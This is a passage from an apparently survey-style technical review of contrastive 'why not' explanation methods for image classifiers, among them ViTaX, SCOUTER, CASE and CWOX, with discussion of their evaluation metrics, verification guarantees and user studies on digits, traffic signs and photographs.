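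It would be more useful to compare ViTaX with the top 121 pixels of the same gradient, chosen without a solver. On an image where ViTaX also marks 121 pixels, the two sets would be identical and so would their fidelity. On MNIST, ViTaX's fidelity was only about 8% higher than TSA's, which suggests that a method can do well on this measure without a proof. The abstract mentions an improvement of over 30%, which fits the results on traffic signs, where ViTaX scored 0.78 and the next best method, the adapted Anchors, scored 0.57.

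Another test kept the marked pixels fixed, replaced pixels elsewhere with ones from images of t, and measured how often the network did not predict t. All six methods scored between 0.93 and 0.99, so the test barely distinguishes them. The test also differs from ViTaX's certificate, which is about changing the marked pixels.

#### The pictures

When the image is a 4 and the target class is 9, the ViTaX map highlights the top of the digit, where a stroke would close the loop. Wang and colleagues contrast this with LIME and Anchors, whose maps cover broader parts of the 4. For a traffic sign with a straight-ahead arrow, the map marks one side of the arrow's shaft when the target is "turn right" and the other side when it is "turn left". These are selected examples, and Wang and colleagues say user studies are still needed.

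They also show a 3 with target 8 at four radii. The marked area is broad at 0.059 and shrinks by 0.216 to the gaps on the left, where an 8 has strokes. They compare the radius to a zoom lens. The ranking doesn't depend on the radius, so each smaller set contains the first pixels of the larger one. Increasing the radius removes the lower-ranked pixels without testing whether the ranking was right.

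Even the largest of these radii allows only a faint grey mark in the gap, about a fifth as bright as a normal stroke. The certificate for the 3 therefore proves that faint marks on the left won't put 8 ahead. It doesn't cover full strokes, which a reader is more likely to wonder about.

### Deeper networks and a weaker guarantee

The usual NNV solvers often perform poorly on deeper networks, so Wang and colleagues used another solver, CP-Star, for five convolutional networks. They averaged the results over only 10 MNIST images. ViTaX took less than 70 seconds per image, with fidelity between 0.16 and 0.55. On the simplest network, it marked 476 pixels, or 61% of the image, at a radius of about 0.10 and 238 pixels at about 0.22. On the largest, a ResNet with about 694,000 parameters, the marked set shrank from 421 pixels to 91.

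ViTaX's guarantee is only probabilistic with CP-Star, although Wang and colleagues call these explanations "formally grounded" and elsewhere describe the guarantee as deterministic. For this solver, they cite *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025), where Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues write in the conclusion that the approach "does not provide deterministic guarantees". Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, also distinguish NNV's sound analysis from its probabilistic mode, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes NNV's sampling method in the same way.

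In its simplest form, the method draws random images from the allowed range, runs the network on each, and measures how far the scores move from their average. It uses one of the largest movements as the limit. With 8,000 draws and the second-largest movement as the limit, Hashemi and colleagues can be 99.7% confident that at least 99.9% of further draws will stay within it. NNV's *Probabilistic Verification Theory* explains that this result applies only to images drawn in the same way, whereas the usual solvers cover the worst case.

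Random sampling can miss adversarial perturbations because they are rare among random changes. Suppose each of 400 pixels has a weight of size 0.1 in the margin, and each can change by up to 0.1. If they all change by the full 0.1 in the worst direction, the margin falls by 4. If each changes by a random amount, most of the effects cancel out, and even the largest fall in 8,000 draws will usually be less than 0.5. A decision with a margin of 1 could then stay the same in every draw, although some images in the range would reverse it.

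Wang and colleagues' results for the network with 15 hidden units allow a rough check of CP-Star's limits. CP-Star marked 130.3 pixels on average and the exact solver marked 129.7, so the limits can't have been far off there. But the exact solver finds the largest group that truly passes, so if both solvers used the same images and radius, CP-Star must have certified at least one group that should have failed. There is no such comparison for the five deeper networks.

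### Searching the network's linear regions

Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, propose a "why not" algorithm that doesn't need a radius. It applies to networks made only of weighted sums and ReLUs. For any given image, each ReLU is either on or off, and as long as none of them switches, every class score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. All the images with the same pattern of on and off units form a region with flat sides. The algorithm searches these regions:

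1. Run the image through the network and record which units are on.
2. Check whether the same region contains any image that the network would assign to t. This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem.
3. If it does, return the formula for the margin in this region as the explanation.
4. If it doesn't, try the regions in which one unit has switched, then two, and so on. When one of them contains an image of class t, return the conditions for the units that switched.

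The four-pixel classifier has no ReLUs, so it has only one region. The algorithm would return the condition that the margin is positive, 1 − 3a > 0, which correctly identifies the upper-left gap and leaves out the strokes that 7 and 9 share. On MNIST, the margin formula would have a weight for each of the 784 pixels. These weights are the gradient of the margin and can be drawn as a picture. ViTaX would also rank pixels better with this gradient than with the gradient of t's score alone.

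If the search has to leave the first region, the answer becomes harder to read because it is then a list of conditions on hidden units, and each condition may involve every pixel. The number of patterns to search can also grow very quickly. The MNIST network used to test ViTaX has 192 hidden units, which gives up to 192 patterns with one unit switched, 18,336 with two and more than a million with three. In the worst case, the number of patterns doubles with every hidden unit. Woods and colleagues expect the search to stop much earlier in practice, because it has to find only one region that contains t.

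The algorithm also measures closeness by the number of units that switch rather than by how much the image changes. A region one switch away might contain images classified as 9 only far from the original 7, or only with pixels darker than black, unless the user adds limits on the pixel values. The algorithm therefore can't show how much of the digit could change while 7 still scores higher than 9.

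Woods and colleagues had control systems with few inputs in mind, and they report no experiments with images or users. They describe their explanations as "arguably not very satisfying" because the conditions are so numerous and complex. They suggest, among other things, training networks in which most weights are zero, so that each condition involves only a few inputs.

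## A classifier trained to show why not

*SCOUTER* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea of training a network to be easier to explain by making the explanation part of the classifier. It replaces the last layer of an image classifier with one that produces a map for every class and computes the class scores from those maps. A positive version of the network learns to mark evidence for each class, and a negative version learns to mark evidence against it. The negative version's map for 9 is used to explain why an image of a 7 is not a 9.

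### One slot per class

SCOUTER adapts slot attention, a method that *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced for separating a scene into objects. A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of cells, each described by a list of numbers. A slot is another list of numbers, which starts at random values. In each round, the attention values for any one cell must add up to 1 across the slots, so the slots compete for cells. Each slot is then updated using the average of the cells, weighted by its attention values. After a few rounds, one slot may represent a ball and another a cube, but any slot can represent any object.

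In SCOUTER, each slot belongs to one class, so MNIST needs ten. The network processes a digit as follows:

1. Run the image through a standard convolutional network and reduce the result to 64 numbers per cell, none of them negative.
2. Compare each slot with each cell, including the cell's position, to get an attention value between 0 and 1.
3. For each class, add up the cells' numbers, weighted by attention. Use the total to update the slot, and repeat the comparison. SCOUTER updates the slots three times.
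4. Compute the class scores from the final attention values.

The slots no longer compete, so the slots for 9 and 2 can both give full attention to the same cell. If a cell's strength is the sum of its 64 numbers, the score of class k is:

- score(k) = e × Σ attention(k, cell) × strength(cell), where the sum runs over all cells

The strengths are the same for every class, so any difference between two scores comes from attention. The map for a class shows its attention values, enlarged to the size of the image.

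The constant e is +1 in the positive version and −1 in the negative one. In both, training pushes the score of the correct class above the others. With e = +1, a class can score highly only if its slot attends to strong cells, so the slots learn to mark features of their own class. With e = −1, no score can rise above 0. The correct class scores highest by staying near 0, while the other classes score lower because their slots attend to features in the image. For an image of a 7, the map for class 7 should therefore be nearly blank, and the map for class 9 should mark the features that count against a 9.

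Li and colleagues control the size of the marked area with an extra loss term, λ times the sum of all the attention values. In a photograph of a hen, the negative version's map for "cock" marks the neck feathers when λ is small and the wattle when it is larger. However, the term does not penalise strength, so halving every attention value and doubling every strength would halve the penalty without changing the scores. A smaller measured area may therefore partly reflect a fainter map rather than a more selective one.

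### The grid of digits

Li and colleagues arrange the MNIST maps in a grid by the actual digit and the digit the user asks about. In the positive grid, the maps are strongest on the diagonal, where the two digits are the same. Weaker marks appear for digits that look alike. The lower half of one 5 looks much like that of a 6, and the circles in a 0 and an 8 give some support for a 9. These off-diagonal maps show what evidence the image contains for the digit asked about, as the per-class maps of an ordinary classifier do.

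The negative grid has a blank diagonal and strong maps almost everywhere else. The maps for "why is this 9 not a 1?" and "why is this 9 not a 7?" mark regions of the 9, and Li and colleagues say that without these regions it would look like the other digit. This fits the idea of a targeted explanation well, but they don't report erasing each region to check whether the network then chose 1 or 7.

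When the image is a 1, the maps for all nine other digits mark the top end of the vertical stroke. Li and colleagues explain that this feature is unique to 1s, so it is enough to rule out every other digit. But this means all nine maps repeat the standard explanation of why the image is a 1, and a user who asks "why not an 8?" learns nothing about 8s.

Nothing in the training discourages this. Suppose a negative classifier for the four-pixel 7 has a cell that responds only when both gaps are empty. The slots for 9 and 2 could both attend to that cell, and the network would classify the 7 correctly. It could also use a separate cell for each gap, which would give a different and more useful answer for each target. Both solutions can have the same scores and the same marked area, so the loss does not favor the more useful one.

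Results on photographs also show that the maps depend on how similar the classes are. On ImageNet, the negative version's average attention was 0.0204 for classes unlike the correct one, 0.0141 for very similar classes, and 0.0097 for the correct class itself. The correct class's map was therefore far from blank in comparison. This matters because the negative version's margin depends on both maps:

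- score(y) − score(t) = Σ (attention(t, cell) − attention(y, cell)) × strength(cell)

For a pair like 7 and 9, a user would do better to look at this difference than at the map for 9 alone.

To check consistency, Li and colleagues used the first ten 6s in the test set rather than picking examples by hand. The positive maps always mark the area near where the lower circle meets the vertical stroke. For "why not a 2?", the negative maps mark the vertical stroke, which a 2 lacks, and the place at the bottom where a 2 would have a horizontal stroke. The method can therefore mark missing features as well as present ones.

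The ten maps look consistent, but some of that consistency may come from the digits' position. MNIST centres every digit, and the attention calculation includes each cell's position, so a slot could learn to favour the same part of the grid in every image. Moving the 6s a few pixels to one side would show whether the marks move with the strokes.

#### A second grid from a later version

*Explainable Image Recognition via Enhanced Slot-attention Based Classifier* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents E-SCOUTER, an improved version from the same group. Its maps for a 1 again use one feature against all the other digits, but that feature is now the middle of the stroke instead of the top end, so the explanations can differ even when both networks recognise a 1 well.

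Wang and colleagues also discuss a 7, counting its straight top line as evidence against both 9 and 2, and the missing line at the bottom as further evidence against 2. For the 9, Greedy-AS marked the gap at the upper left instead. Each explanation could be right for its own network, since the top of a 9 is usually curved.

Other marks are harder to interpret because the map shows only where the evidence is. For an 8 with target 7, Wang and colleagues say the map marks "the horizontal line", as it does for ten different 8s. But a 7 has a horizontal line too, and most 8s don't have an obvious one. For the 1 with target 7, they suggest the mark could mean the stroke is too upright or that the 7's horizontal stroke is missing.

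### Accuracy and explanation scores

Replacing the last layer costs little accuracy on general photographs, but more on birds. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, using ResNeSt-26 for SCOUTER and ResNet-50 for E-SCOUTER:

| Model and photographs | Ordinary classifier | Positive version | Negative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUTER, 100 ImageNet classes | 80.8 | 79.9 | 79.5 |
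| SCOUTER, 100 bird species | 75.4 | 73.6 | 74.9 |
| E-SCOUTER, 1,000 ImageNet classes | 75.5 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| E-SCOUTER, bird species (CUB-200) | 78.5 | 77.3 | 75.4 |

SCOUTER's training became unstable above 100 classes and often failed completely. E-SCOUTER fixes this by dividing each attention value by one plus the sum of the class's attention values over the image, which stops the total from growing too large. Its negative version still loses about three points on birds. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the species look alike and each has few training images, which makes it hard to find evidence that holds for every image in a class. People are most likely to ask why a classifier did not choose another class in cases like these.

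Li and colleagues compared the explanations on the 100 ImageNet classes. Precision is the proportion of the map inside a box around the object. Insertion and deletion add or remove the highest-ranked pixels, as in the tests of Greedy-AS. These are the results for the negative version and for two rivals modified to show evidence against a class:

| Method | Precision (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
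|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUTER, λ = 1 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| SCOUTER, λ = 3 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| SCOUTER, λ = 10 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| GradCAM | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Smooth GradCAM++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

SCOUTER does well here, especially with λ = 1, but Li and colleagues ran the rival methods on the ordinary classifier, so the scores in the table reflect differences between the networks as well as between the explanations. Running GradCAM on SCOUTER's network would have separated the two effects. Li and colleagues also graded the negative maps only for the class least similar to the correct one. For digits, that would be like explaining why a 1 is not an 8, which is easier and less useful than explaining why a 7 is not a 9.

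Precision is a weak test of a targeted explanation, because a map that marked the whole bird would get a perfect score whichever species the user named. It also doesn't measure whether the network relies on the marked region. When λ rises from 1 to 3, SCOUTER's precision improves but its deletion score gets much worse.

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They trained a brain-scan classifier with a loss that encourages consistent GradCAM maps. The share of the map inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18%. Insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, deletion worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a third test of the same kind did not change. They did not test SCOUTER, but their warning applies to any claim that its maps must be better because they fit the object more tightly.

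SCOUTER also has very low infidelity, a measure of how badly a map predicts the effect of added image noise on the output. The negative version scored between 0.001 and 0.020, while the best competing method scored 0.105. But the lowest value came with λ = 10, which had the smallest marked area and the worst deletion score. A very faint map predicts almost no change, which is often correct for a class the network had already ruled out.

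E-SCOUTER's negative version also outperformed the other methods tested on ImageNet in precision, deletion and infidelity, but GradCAM++ did better on insertion and on stability under small amounts of noise. E-SCOUTER produces its maps in the same pass that classifies the image, in about 0.2 seconds.

### Is the map faithful because the score comes from it?

SCOUTER's main advantage is that its maps are used in the decision, although this guarantees less than it seems to. Changing its attention values would change its scores directly, whereas gradient maps are calculated after the decision and may misdescribe the network.

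The attention map leaves out the strengths. Suppose the map for 9 gives one cell an attention of 0.8 and another 0.2, and their strengths are 1 and 10. The first cell looks four times as important, but it contributes only 0.8 to the evidence against 9, while the second contributes 2. Multiplying attention by strength before drawing the map would fix this, and the values would then add up to the score, apart from its sign.

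The layers before the attention are a bigger problem, because SCOUTER's score is a sum over cells, not pixels, and these layers can make a cell's numbers depend on pixels far away from it. In the last layer of a ResNet-18, the network used for the digits, a cell near the centre can respond to any part of an image of the size used here. A cell in the middle of a 9 could therefore encode that the top loop is closed, and the map would mark the middle. The area loss may encourage this, because gathering evidence from the whole digit into one cell makes the marked area smaller.

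Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) call this problem "spatial explanation misalignment" in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. They study classifiers that explain their decisions by comparing parts of an image with learned examples, and that also compute their maps in a late layer. *Tell me why* (2025) notes that explanations from such models are often unfaithful, even though the design is supposed to ensure faithfulness.

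More recent work shows that a cell in a late layer can carry information from well outside the part of the image beneath it. In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) searched for the changes to an image that would suppress the activation of a single cell in the last convolutional layer. In a ResNet-101, some cells depended mainly on the part of the image beneath them, but others depended on much of the animal and its background. In deep face-recognition networks, cells at the top of the grid depended on the centre of the face. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) found that hiding the object in a photograph lowered the activation of background cells by about 53 points in vision transformers, although some of that drop may occur because hiding the object makes the image unusual. Neither study tested SCOUTER, but SCOUTER uses the same kind of late-layer cells.

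Attention can also be a poor guide to what matters. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) tested this in networks that detect fake speech, by intervening on the inputs to the attention mechanism. The correlation between attention and actual influence was 0.62 in one setting and −0.28 (not statistically significant) in another. The attention maps were stable in both settings, so the consistency of SCOUTER's explanations across the ten 6s is not evidence that they are faithful.

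Even a perfectly faithful SCOUTER map would explain only SCOUTER's own decisions. Someone who wants to know why an existing classifier rejected 9 would have to train a replacement, which might reject 9 for a different reason. The positive and negative versions of SCOUTER are also separate networks. Li and colleagues tested both on eye photographs with two classes, normal and glaucoma. With only two classes, "why glaucoma?" and "why not normal?" are the same question, but Li and colleagues note that the two versions may give different evidence.

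### Both sides of the comparison in one network

*DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) avoids the need for two networks. It adds a slot-based classifier to an existing image encoder and leaves the encoder's weights unchanged. The slots detect 144 visual patterns, or concepts, across the encoder's 12 layers. Each concept can add evidence for several classes but never subtract it. For any two classes y and t, the map shows each concept's contribution to y minus its contribution to t, spread over the region where the concept appears. Positive areas favour y and negative areas favour t. Apart from a constant for each class, the values add up exactly to the margin.

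This map explains the margin, so it is much closer to a targeted explanation than SCOUTER's negative map is. Huang and colleagues group the concepts into four to six scales to make the result easier to read, with each scale contrasting two groups of diagnoses. On skin photographs, the classifier averaged 86.1% accuracy across the classes, compared with 71.1% for a simple classifier on the encoder's last layer.

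They also tested whether the explanation identifies what the network uses. They drew a green dot on 90% of the melanoma images in the training set and 5% of the others, so the network learned to associate the dot with melanoma. When they moved the dot to other classes in the test images, accuracy fell to 58.1%. Most of the dot's evidence for melanoma was on one scale, and removing that scale raised accuracy to 78.0%. Removing the best of the other scales lowered accuracy slightly. This is much stronger evidence than an explanation image that looks right, but it concerns the scales, not the exact location of the marks.

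The location problem remains because the encoder, a vision transformer, mixes information from distant parts of the image before passing it to the slots. Clinicians have not yet checked the names of the scales in a blinded study, and Huang and colleagues did not try the method on digits.

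## Testing whether the map changes with the class

SCOUTER marked the same end of a 1 whichever other digit the user asked about, and LRP's map of a 2 stayed almost the same when the target changed from 0 to 7. A few pictures are enough to show this behavior, but finding out how often a method does this requires a measure of class sensitivity.

*There and Back Again* (2020) measures the correlation between an image's maps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes. GradCAM did well, with a negative correlation. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) describes a similar measure, on the grounds that a faithful method should explain different decisions differently. But this is an easy test, because the lowest-scoring class usually has little to do with the image, and people are more likely to ask about a class that scored almost as high as the top one.

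### Counting shared pixels

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, use the two highest-scoring classes instead. They make a map for each class, take the top 5% of pixels from each map, and calculate what proportion the two sets share.

On an MNIST digit, the top 5% of pixels is 39 pixels. Suppose one method's maps for "why a 7?" and "why a 9?" share 22 of their top 39 pixels, mostly along the top bar, which is an overlap of 56%. Suppose another method's maps for "why not a 9?" and "why not a 2?" share only 6, at the left end of the bar, which is an overlap of 15%. Two random maps would share about 2 pixels, or 5%.

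Williamson and colleagues count a method as class-sensitive if its median overlap is significantly below 50%. They check this with a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works as follows:

1. Subtract 50% from the overlap for each image.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs.
3. Add up the ranks of the positive differences. A small total is evidence that the median is below 50%.

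For example, overlaps of 10%, 25%, 40%, 45% and 70% give differences of −40, −25, −10, −5 and +20. The only positive difference has rank 3, so the total is 3. Of the 32 possible combinations of signs, 5 give a total of 3 or less. If each sign is equally likely to be plus or minus, the p-value is therefore 5/32, or about 0.16, which is not significant.

Williamson and colleagues drew 1,000 images for each network and kept those it classified correctly. They tested GradCAM and four of its variants, which weight or combine the feature maps differently, along with their own method, CASE. These are the p-values on ImageNet, where a value below 0.05 is a pass:

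| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.87 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| GradCAM++ | 0.018 | <0.0001 | 1 | <0.0001 |
| Score-CAM | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| CASE | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |

The five existing methods fail in 10 of 20 cases. A p-value of 1 means that the overlaps were clearly above 50%, while GradCAM's 0.87 on ConvNeXt suggests a median closer to the threshold. The threshold is lenient, since 50% is ten times the overlap expected between random maps, but it is harder for coarse maps to meet. ResNet-50's last layer normally has only 7 by 7 cells, so the top 5% of the image covers two or three of them. Two maps that peak in the same cell will therefore share many of their top pixels even if they differ elsewhere.

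#### The same network passes and fails

Every method passed on DenseNet-201. Williamson and colleagues also retrained DenseNet-201 from five random starting points on the second dataset, CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes. Every method passed each time.

They then returned to the ImageNet version and made the maps from the normalisation layer just before the classifier instead. GradCAM, GradCAM++, Ablation-CAM and LayerCAM now all had a p-value of 1. Counting these results instead of the original ones would raise the failures from 10 to 14 out of 20.

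Williamson and colleagues suggest that the original layer, the network's last convolution, is more selective. Fewer than 20 of its channels are active for a typical class, compared with several hundred in the other networks. But this layer produces only 32 channels in the standard DenseNet-201 design, so fewer than 20 is not especially sparse. The classifier receives 1,920 channels, most of them from earlier layers. The maps that passed may therefore have differed between classes partly because they left out most of the evidence.

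### How CASE separates the classes

CASE changes the gradient that GradCAM uses. To explain class u, it finds the three classes that the network most often confuses with u on a set of validation images, and averages the gradients of their scores. It then removes the part of u's gradient that points in the same direction as this average:

- new gradient = g(u) − [g(u) · m / (m · m)] × m

Here g(u) is the gradient of u's score, m is the average gradient of the confused classes, and the dot multiplies two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. CASE multiplies the new gradient by the network's activations and finishes the map as GradCAM does. (Williamson and colleagues use "target class" for u, the class being explained.)

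To answer "why not a 9?", one could use 9 as the only comparison class. But CASE's projection doesn't do the same thing as subtracting the gradient of 9. In the four-pixel classifier, treating each pixel as an activation:

- g(7) = (−1, 2, −1, 1)
- g(9) = (2, 2, −1, 1)
- g(7) · g(9) = 4, and g(9) · g(9) = 10
- new gradient = g(7) − 0.4 × g(9) = (−1.8, 1.2, −0.6, 0.6)

Multiplying by the pixel values gives 1.2 for the top bar, 0.6 for the diagonal and 0 for both gaps. The top bar still ranks first, although it adds the same amount to both scores. With mid-grey as the reference value, the upper-left gap ranks first with 0.9, but the top bar still gets 0.6. Plain subtraction would give the bar 0 in both cases.

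CASE passed the overlap test on all four networks, including both DenseNet layers tested. This is expected, because it was built to remove what is shared by classes the network confuses. Williamson and colleagues also tried 1, 3, 5 and 10 comparison classes and found little difference in overlap. That is encouraging for questions about one class, but their single class was always the one the network confused most with u, not one a user had chosen.

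To check that the maps still mark pixels the network uses, they removed the top-ranked pixels and measured the drop in the predicted class's probability. CASE had the largest average drop on ResNet-50, at 0.141, but its lead was not significant. On VGG-19 its drop was 0.132, significantly less than LayerCAM's 0.154 and Score-CAM's 0.147. (The text of the paper also lists GradCAM++ as beating CASE on VGG-19, but the results table gives it a drop of only 0.102.)

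Williamson and colleagues point out that the pixels that best separate two classes aren't necessarily the ones that lower confidence most when removed. This is a fair defence of CASE, but it also means the test can't show whether CASE found the right pixels. Measuring the change in the margin between the two classes would be more informative.

### Why a low overlap is not enough

Random maps would pass the overlap test easily, with an overlap of about 5%. A blank map has no top 5%, so its overlap with another map depends on how the program breaks ties. This matters for Score-CAM, which passed on three networks but, according to Williamson and colleagues, often produced no visible explanation.

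Contrastive maps can also pass this test automatically, because subtraction makes the maps for two rival classes exact negatives of each other. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) confirmed this for the two most likely classes when they repeated Wang and Wang's experiments on birds. No pixel can be positive in both maps, so if each map has enough positive pixels to fill its top 5%, the overlap is zero, even for a network with random weights.

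A better test for targeted explanations would keep y fixed and change only t, by comparing the map for "why 7 rather than 9?" with the map for "why 7 rather than 2?". These maps are not negatives of each other, so a low overlap is no longer guaranteed.

Even then, a high overlap can be correct. An 8 and a 9 both have a closed upper loop, so the maps for "why is this 7 not an 8?" and "why is this 7 not a 9?" should both mark the upper-left gap. The map for 8 should also mark where the lower loop would go, but it could easily share more than half its pixels with the map for 9. A method that avoided this overlap would have to leave out a good reason. Williamson and colleagues expect maps for unrelated classes to differ more than maps for similar ones, but they use the same threshold for every pair.

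The check used for Greedy-AS could also distinguish useful differences between maps from random ones. This would mean changing the pixels marked against one target and seeing whether that affects this target more than the other. Changing randomly marked pixels would not have this effect, and the check would not penalize two maps for correctly marking the same region.

### Why a husky, and why not a shih-tzu

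Elisha and colleagues classify explanations by the user's question, according to whether it names an alternative and whether it concerns a single class or a group. "Why a husky?" is about a single class, and "why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" adds an alternative. "Why a dog?" and "why a car and not a truck?" are the equivalent questions about groups. A map that marks fur texture might be a good answer to the question about the shih-tzu but a poor one to why the animal is a dog and not a cat.

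Deletion, the usual test, tracks only the predicted class, so a map can score well without marking anything that separates a husky from a shih-tzu. Some measures also involve the named class, such as ViTaX's fidelity score, which tracks the score of class t. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed two more, CAUC and CDROP, which track the probability of the first class multiplied by one minus the probability of its rivals. Elisha and colleagues object that this product gives misleading results when the rival starts with a low probability, as it normally does for a clear digit.

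They propose four scores of their own. Each removes between 10% and 90% of the pixels, in order of rank, and summarises the resulting curve by its area:

- **CCS**, for one class against another, measures the lead of class A over class B after removing the pixels that favour B.
- **CGC**, for one class against the rest of its group, averages the fall in the class's probability and the mean rise in the probabilities of the group.
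- **PGS**, for a whole group, measures the mean fall in the probabilities of its classes.
- **CGS**, for one group against another, averages the mean fall in the first group and the mean rise in the second.

To make ordinary methods contrastive, they apply them to the difference between two class scores. The comparison covers four networks and three sets of photographs, with B always the highest-scoring other class in the same group as A. These are the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with deletion for comparison:

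| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | CCS (higher is better) | CGC (higher is better) | PGS (higher is better) | CGS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated integrated attributions | 11.4 | 25.1 | 5.4 | 46.2 | 36.4 |
| GradCAM | 14.7 | 22.6 | 4.5 | 42.6 | 32.5 |
| Score-CAM | 14.6 | 22.1 | 4.4 | 41.7 | 31.6 |
| SHAP | 20.3 | 15.9 | 3.3 | 33.2 | 26.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 18.5 | 13.5 | 2.7 | 27.6 | 23.5 |

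Iterated integrated attributions, which extends integrated gradients to several layers of the network, also came first on both vision transformers. Three of the four people who proposed the taxonomy helped develop this method. It came only third on CDROP. Elisha and colleagues take this as a sign that CDROP is flawed, but it could equally mean that the method is less good at contrast than their own scores suggest.

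The table gives little support to the claim that deletion misses something important, because the new scores rank the methods in almost the same order as deletion does. Only two pairs of neighbours swap places. A more direct test would have compared CCS scores for ordinary and contrastive maps. If the ordinary maps scored much worse, that would show that a map can explain well why the classifier chose "husky" but explain poorly why it didn't choose "shih-tzu".

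Elisha and colleagues also conclude that groups are easier to explain than single classes, because PGS and CGS are higher than CCS and CGC. But the four scores use different formulas, so their values can't be compared. The scale is also unclear. PGS reaches 46, but the published formula allows a mean fall of at most 20 percentage points, because every group has at least five classes and their probabilities add up to at most 1.

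CCS has a further problem on digits because it measures the lead that remains, not how much the lead has changed. Suppose a network gives an image a 99% probability of being a 7. About four fifths of a typical MNIST image is blank, and blackening a blank pixel changes nothing. If a map ranked all the blank pixels first, nearly the whole lead would remain for most of the test. The map would get an excellent score regardless of where strokes would need to be added to make a 9. Elisha and colleagues found similar trends with blurring and other alternatives to blackening, but only on photographs.

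### Can people use the difference?

Xie and colleagues tested whether people can tell which map belongs to which class. Their method, CWOX, explains all of a network's most likely classes together. It first groups classes that often appear together among the network's top answers. For a photograph of musical instruments, one group was cello and violin, and the other was acoustic guitar, banjo and electric guitar. CWOX then subtracts maps in two stages:

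1. Contrast each group with the other groups, to find the part of the image it refers to.
2. Within that part, contrast each class with the others in its group.

In the example, the first stage separates the two sides of the photograph. The second stage marks the bottom of the instrument's body as evidence for a cello over a violin, and the middle of the strings as evidence for a violin over a cello. If there is only one group, the method reduces to ordinary subtraction within that group.

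For the study, Xie and colleagues showed people a photograph, two heat maps and the names of two classes that the network tends to confuse. The task was to match the maps to the names, so guessing would be right half the time. The participants were 60 postgraduates on a machine learning course and 60 first-year undergraduates, and each person saw only one kind of map:

| Maps shown | Postgraduates' accuracy | Undergraduates' accuracy |
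|---|---|---|
| A separate map for each class | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| One map multiplied by the inverse of the other | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| CWOX | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The separate maps did not help, while CWOX helped a lot. This matching test is better than pixel overlap because random maps would fail it. But people can also match maps to classes using what they already know. In one example, the CWOX map for "ambulance" marks a red cross and the map for "police van" doesn't. Anyone could match these correctly, whether or not the network relied on the cross. A method that drew a plausible missing stroke for every digit would do just as well on this test.

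*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) removed this clue by using bird species and hiding their names. Participants saw four explanations of one photograph, each for a different species, and tried to pick the one for the correct species. With GradCAM, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong, about the same as guessing. When they saw one explanation, they believed 67.2% of the network's wrong answers. These were standard maps, and they failed when the network was wrong, which is when a person trying to catch a mistake most needs help.

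*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) used the same tasks to test a contrastive method in a pilot study with 33 people. The classifier divides a bird into parts and processes each separately, so evidence from one part can't affect another. The explanation compares each part's contribution to the predicted species with its average contribution to the next three species. It therefore contrasts the prediction with several classes at once rather than with one the user names.

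| Task | GradCAM | Contrastive parts |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the correct species from four explanations | 40.4% | 43.4% |
| Choose the species the network predicted | 38.4% | 51.5% |
| Judge whether a prediction is right | 64.6% | 53.4% |

The difference in choosing the correct species could easily be due to chance (p = 0.81). The gain in predicting the network's answer was larger, but Tomczyk and colleagues report no significance test for it. GradCAM was better at helping people judge whether the network was right, which they would need to know to correct it. The contrastive explanations also came with percentages and a training photograph for comparison, so even a clear advantage would not have shown that the contrast caused it.

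Studies of standard maps also give reason for caution. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people with LRP maps predicted a network's answers correctly only 60.7% of the time, and less than half the time on images it misclassified. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023), Im, Andreas and Zhou found no significant improvement when people used maps to choose between models or to predict how a model would respond to a changed image. Even an artificial map designed to make the answer obvious produced no significant improvement, although the maps did help people describe the models more accurately.

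A heat map that stays the same for every target class could also mislead users, because it looks like an explanation for the class they asked about. An experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* found a similar problem with maps that showed whatever stood out in the image, regardless of the classifier. Participants who trained with these maps became worse at predicting the classifier's decisions than people who had seen no maps.

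None of these experiments tested targeted maps of digits, but in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked people to explain a network's mistakes by editing the MNIST digits it had misclassified. They compared these edits with those produced by CEM, Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method and two other methods. People made larger, meaningful edits that brought the digit closer to a typical example of the other class, rather than looking for the smallest change. A user who asks "why not a 9?" may therefore expect to see the whole missing side of the loop, even if a few grey pixels would be enough to change the network's output.
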